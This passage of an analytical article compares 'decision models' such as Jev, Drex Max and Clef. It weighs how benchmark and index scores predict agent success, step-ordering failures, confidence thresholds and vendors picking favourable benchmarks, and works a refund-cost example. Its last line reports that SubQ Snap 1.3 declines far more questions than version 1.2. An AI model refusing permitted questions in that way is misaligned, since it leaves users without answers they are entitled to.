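The index covers some of an agent's choices better than others:

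| Decision in an agent workflow | Closest test in the index | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject something in a document | AA-Paperclip | 30% |
| Judge a workplace document | EvalSafe-O\*NET-AA | 15% |
| Admit that the answer is unknown | The two knowledge tests | 30% |
| Call a tool, ask the user or answer directly | When2Call | 10% |
| Retry or stop after a failed step | No dedicated test | – |
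| Check another model's output | No dedicated test | – |

Artificial Analysis does not describe any of the six tests as running an agent from start to finish. Tool calling also has so little weight in the index that a rival could have scored several points higher than Drex Max on it and still finished second.

### What a high score would have to predict

A company that picks a model for its agent by index score is making four assumptions:

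1. The tests ask about the kinds of decision the agent will face.
2. A model that answers separate questions well also chooses good steps.
3. Good steps add up to finished jobs.
4. Confidence that is accurate on the index stays accurate in the company's own work.

The best argument for the index's coverage is that most agent decisions depend on reading, and document tests exercise much the same skill. Li and colleagues found that 65% of the list choices required interpreting the context, and only 18% were lookups.

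Tool calls are harder to test with a fixed answer key, because the right choice depends on the language model doing the rest of the task. A web search is wasted if that model can answer correctly without it. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) therefore runs each task three ways: without the tool, with the tool required, and with the tool optional. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that language models often call tools they don't need, although a simple classifier can predict from their internal state whether a tool is needed. A separate decision model normally has no access to that state.

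### From separate questions to full runs

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *System1-Arena*, compared models on 78,362 ordinary questions, 6,943 questions about recorded agent steps, and full runs in 127 interactive environments, including web shopping and coding. Drex Max does not appear in their results, but several of its competitors do:

| Model | Type | Ordinary questions | Single agent steps | Full runs completed |
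|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Language model | 73.9% | 71.3% | 32.9% |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | Decision model | 73.0% | 67.8% | 26.5% |
| Jev 1.13 | Decision model | 72.6% | 67.8% | 17.4% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Decision model | 70.9% | 65.2% | 12.4% |
| OpenAI Decisions API | Decision model | 68.6% | 67.2% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Language model | 65.3% | 67.8% | 5.7% |

Ordinary questions separate strong decision models from weak ones. Three models that answered only 41% to 50% of them correctly also did badly on agent steps and completed about 1% to 2% of full runs. But stronger models with nearly equal scores completed very different numbers of full runs. Vega, Jev and Qwen3.5-9B tied on single steps, yet Vega completed more than four times as many runs as Qwen.

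The same probably applies to the Decision Index. A model that scores 73 is likely to work better in an agent than one that scores 50, but a gap of a point or two is a poor reason to choose one model over another.

Microsoft-Decision-1, a retrained version of Qwen3.5-9B, illustrates how loosely the three measures are connected. Retraining raised accuracy on ordinary questions by 5.6 points and lowered accuracy on single steps by about 2.7 points, yet the retrained model completed more than twice as many full runs as the original.

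Jev, Vega and Microsoft-Decision-1 left 13% to 14% of the single-step questions unanswered, and Chen and colleagues counted these as errors. One possible cause is that some agent histories exceeded the models' input limits. If so, Drex Max's long input limit would be an advantage that would not show up in a test with short inputs.

### Good steps in the wrong order

Chen and colleagues suggest that mistakes accumulate. A recorded step starts from a fixed situation, but in a full run each mistake changes the situation for every later step.

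*Actor, Judge, or Teacher* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identified a more specific problem using ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Jev completed 70.8% of the tasks that involved placing two objects in either order, but only 14.7% of those that required cleaning, heating or cooling an object before placing it. In many failed runs, the model skipped that step and put the object down.

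The researchers then examined 116 situations in which the model was holding, say, an unheated mug beside the table. Jev assigned 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down and 14.6% to the steps needed first. When they removed the table from the goal, leaving only "heat a mug", the probability of the necessary steps rose to 77.6%. Jev could therefore identify the right step, but gave it less probability when the goal also included an easier one. A general reminder that some requirements depend on others changed the success rates of the six models tested by between −2.8 and +5.2 points.

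AA-Paperclip also requires a series of correct answers, but its 15 questions are all about one document that does not change, so a model cannot fail by doing things in the wrong order.

### Using a decision model for only some steps

A company can avoid much of this trouble by using the decision model for only part of the job. Li and colleagues turned written skills into programs that run mechanical steps as code and use a decision model to choose from lists. A language model does the writing and takes over when confidence is below a threshold. The programs also set much of the order of the steps, which may prevent the mistakes that Liu and colleagues observed.

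With this arrangement, Jev completed 96.3% of ALFWorld tasks, the same share as when a language model made every choice. The researchers' own small decision model completed 95.5% with a threshold and 40.3% without one. Accurate confidence can therefore matter a great deal in an agent, which supports rewarding it in the index.

Turning the skills into programs cut the cost of a job by an average of 81%, and adding the decision model, Jev, raised the saving only to 84%.

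Good calibration on the index does not provide a threshold for a particular job. Li and colleagues set a threshold of 0.918 on some workflows and then applied it to others. On a customer-service test, it let their model make only 40% of the choices, while a threshold fitted to that work let it make 98%, with 91% agreement with the language model. On a shopping test, the 0.918 threshold let the model make 55% of the choices, and only 80% of those agreed with the language model.

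Confidence can also be less useful on harder questions. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García (2026) found Jev better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol on medical exam questions. But on diagnostic cases, Jev's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Judging work after the fact

Decision models seem better at judging an agent's steps than at choosing them. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model, using Jev to score each of its actions after the run ended. The trained model completed 82.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% when it learned only from whether each run succeeded. When Jev chose the steps, it completed 42.9%. A model that can see the rest of the run can more easily tell whether a step, such as heating a mug, was useful.

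A company can also use a decision model to find failed runs in its logs. Saha and Husain tested six models on 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent. People had checked these logs for errors such as a failed booking. A model had to catch at least 80% of the failures, and at least 80% of its warnings had to be correct. Perplexity's Decider, Liquid AI's d1-ultra and OpenAI's Decisions API could meet both requirements with a suitable threshold.

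The evidence for Drex Max is also stronger on judging than on acting. In Subramanian's tests, the model listed as DReX-Max was better calibrated than every language model judge, whose calibration errors ranged from 0.038 to 0.087. But the model was judging other models' responses, so the tests don't show how well it would run an agent.

### Arize's comparison of eight decision models

Bennett's October comparison covers two uses that the index largely leaves out: checking another model's output and choosing among an agent's tools. It appeared on the blog of Arize, which sells software for evaluating AI systems. The eight models went through three rounds, presented as a knockout:

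| Round | What the models had to do |
|---|---|
| Hallucination detection | Spot answers with unsupported claims, using the public RAGTruth dataset |
| Language model evaluation | Grade a language model's output with Phoenix, Arize's open-source tool |
| Agent routing | Choose the right tool or skill for a request |

The leading models were close on accuracy but differed more in speed, cost, where a company could run them, and sensitivity to a question's wording. Most of the models flipped their answers when Arize asked a question "the wrong way".

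Arize benefits when companies decide they need to evaluate their models, and it offers Jev as a judge in its own product. These interests are a reason to be cautious about its advice to test, but they give it no obvious reason to favour Clef 27B, the model it recommended.

Average accuracy can hide the effect of changing a question. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that reordering the options makes a model get some decisions wrong that it had previously got right, even when its overall accuracy is stable. If ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong ones become right, accuracy is unchanged, but ten jobs that used to work now fail. The index's Symmetry Score penalises such changes, but only on its own 120 questions.

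Changing the question can also make a model more useful. When Liu and colleagues asked Jev whether each action had helped, useful actions scored 0.36 higher on average than actions that changed nothing. When they asked whether the task would succeed, the gap was 0.05. A model trained with the second question completed 69.3% of the tasks, fewer than one trained without Jev.

### Why Clef did well with Arize and badly on AA-Paperclip

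Clef 27B is almost certainly the same Clef that passed only 36% of AA-Paperclip documents. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) announced Clef and Clef-flash on 1 October, six days before Arize published its comparison. CodeReport Global's *Cloudflare Clef Decision Models* (2026) gives Clef's size as 27 billion parameters. Cloudflare could have updated the model before Artificial Analysis tested it, but an update isn't needed to explain the difference in results.

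The all-pass rule could explain much of the gap between Clef and Drex Max. If Clef's mistakes are independent, its pass rate implies that it gets about 93% of individual answers right, only about four points behind Drex Max.

The number of items in a request may also affect the results. hev mind's *Jev has company* (2026) tested how well decision models sort search results, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order. Clef-flash scored 0.498 when it received one document per call and 0.283 when it received 30 at once. If Clef has the same weakness, putting 15 questions in one request could make its answers worse.

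Arize also considered cost and deployment options, and Cloudflare offers Clef as an open-source model. Clef's consistency when questions are reworded is a less convincing explanation, because it kept the same answer on only 67% of AA-Symmetry questions.

### How several models can each be first

Several models have come first in tests outside the index. Ant Digital Technologies' model, which EconoTimes identifies as LingDT-Decision-1.0 27B, came first across 23 benchmarks. According to Smith, Microsoft says Microsoft-Decision-1 had the highest accuracy across 36 benchmarks, with nearly 150,000 questions kept out of its training. *Intern-Decision* (2026) reports an average of 90.0% for its own 4-billion-parameter model on seven sets of tests, against 88.7% for Jev.

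These claims can all be true because each developer chose its own benchmarks and rivals. Smith notes that independent evidence for Microsoft's claim is limited, and Chen and colleagues placed the model below both Jev and Vega. Their results show how the choice of questions alone can change the winner:

| Decision model | Safety | Structured data | Judging AI output | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
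| Jev 1.13 | **86.7%** | 78.7% | 68.4% | 44.1% |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | 85.1% | **83.0%** | 68.4% | 43.8% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 82.9% | 78.9% | **68.5%** | 40.7% |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 81.0% | 76.0% | 67.3% | **48.3%** |

Each model ranks first in one column. A developer can honestly find a set of benchmarks on which its model scores highest, especially if it trained the model for that kind of work.

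The answer key can also affect what a test measures. In *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, paddo (2026) points out that TypeSafe's launch tests for Jev measured agreement with larger language models, not correctness.

### Testing a model on one's own cases

A company can learn more by testing a model on a few hundred of its own cases than from a small difference on any leaderboard. Running the model costs almost nothing. paddo ran Jev on 9,081 uncertain product matches for 32 cents, so 300 similar cases would cost about one cent. Most of the expense is people's time to decide the right answers.

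Here is an example with invented numbers. A company's agent decides whether to grant refunds, and staff have labelled 300 past requests. A human review costs $0.50 and a wrong decision costs $5. Acting on the model's answer is cheaper than a review if the expected cost of a mistake is below $0.50, so the answer needs a chance of being right above

1 − 0.50 / 5 = 0.9.

The company groups the model's answers by confidence and compares the costs, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes:

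| Model's confidence | Cases | Right | Cost of acting | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 or more | 160 | 157 (98%) | $15 | $80 |
| 0.90 to 0.97 | 80 | 68 (85%) | $60 | $40 |
| Below 0.90 | 60 | 39 (65%) | $105 | $30 |

The model is right 88% of the time overall, but it is overconfident in the middle group. A threshold of 0.90, which would be correct for a calibrated model, would cost $105 in total here. Raising it to 0.97 cuts the cost to $85. Reviewing everything would cost $150, and acting on everything $180.

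However, the middle group has only 80 cases, so the standard error of its 85% accuracy is about four points, and its true accuracy could still be above 90%. The company should label more cases from this group before setting the threshold, then test the threshold on cases it did not use to choose it.

Next, the company should reorder the options, reword the question and run the same cases again. A changed answer does little harm if its confidence is below the threshold in both versions, because a person will review it anyway. Changed answers above the threshold would reach customers.

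For an agent, the company also needs to run whole jobs, because accuracy on single steps poorly predicts how many jobs the agent will finish. Li and colleagues found that 20 trial runs were enough to set a threshold for each of their workflows, while five gave unstable results. They treated a language model's choices as correct, which saves labelling but leaves the model's mistakes undetected.

The company should repeat the test whenever it changes or updates the model. In one search test in hev mind's *OpenAI makes four* (2026), OpenAI's Decisions API discarded a quarter of the relevant documents at a threshold of 0.1, which had worked for Jev. A new version of the same model can also behave differently. SubQ Snap 1.3 declined far more questions than version 1.2.
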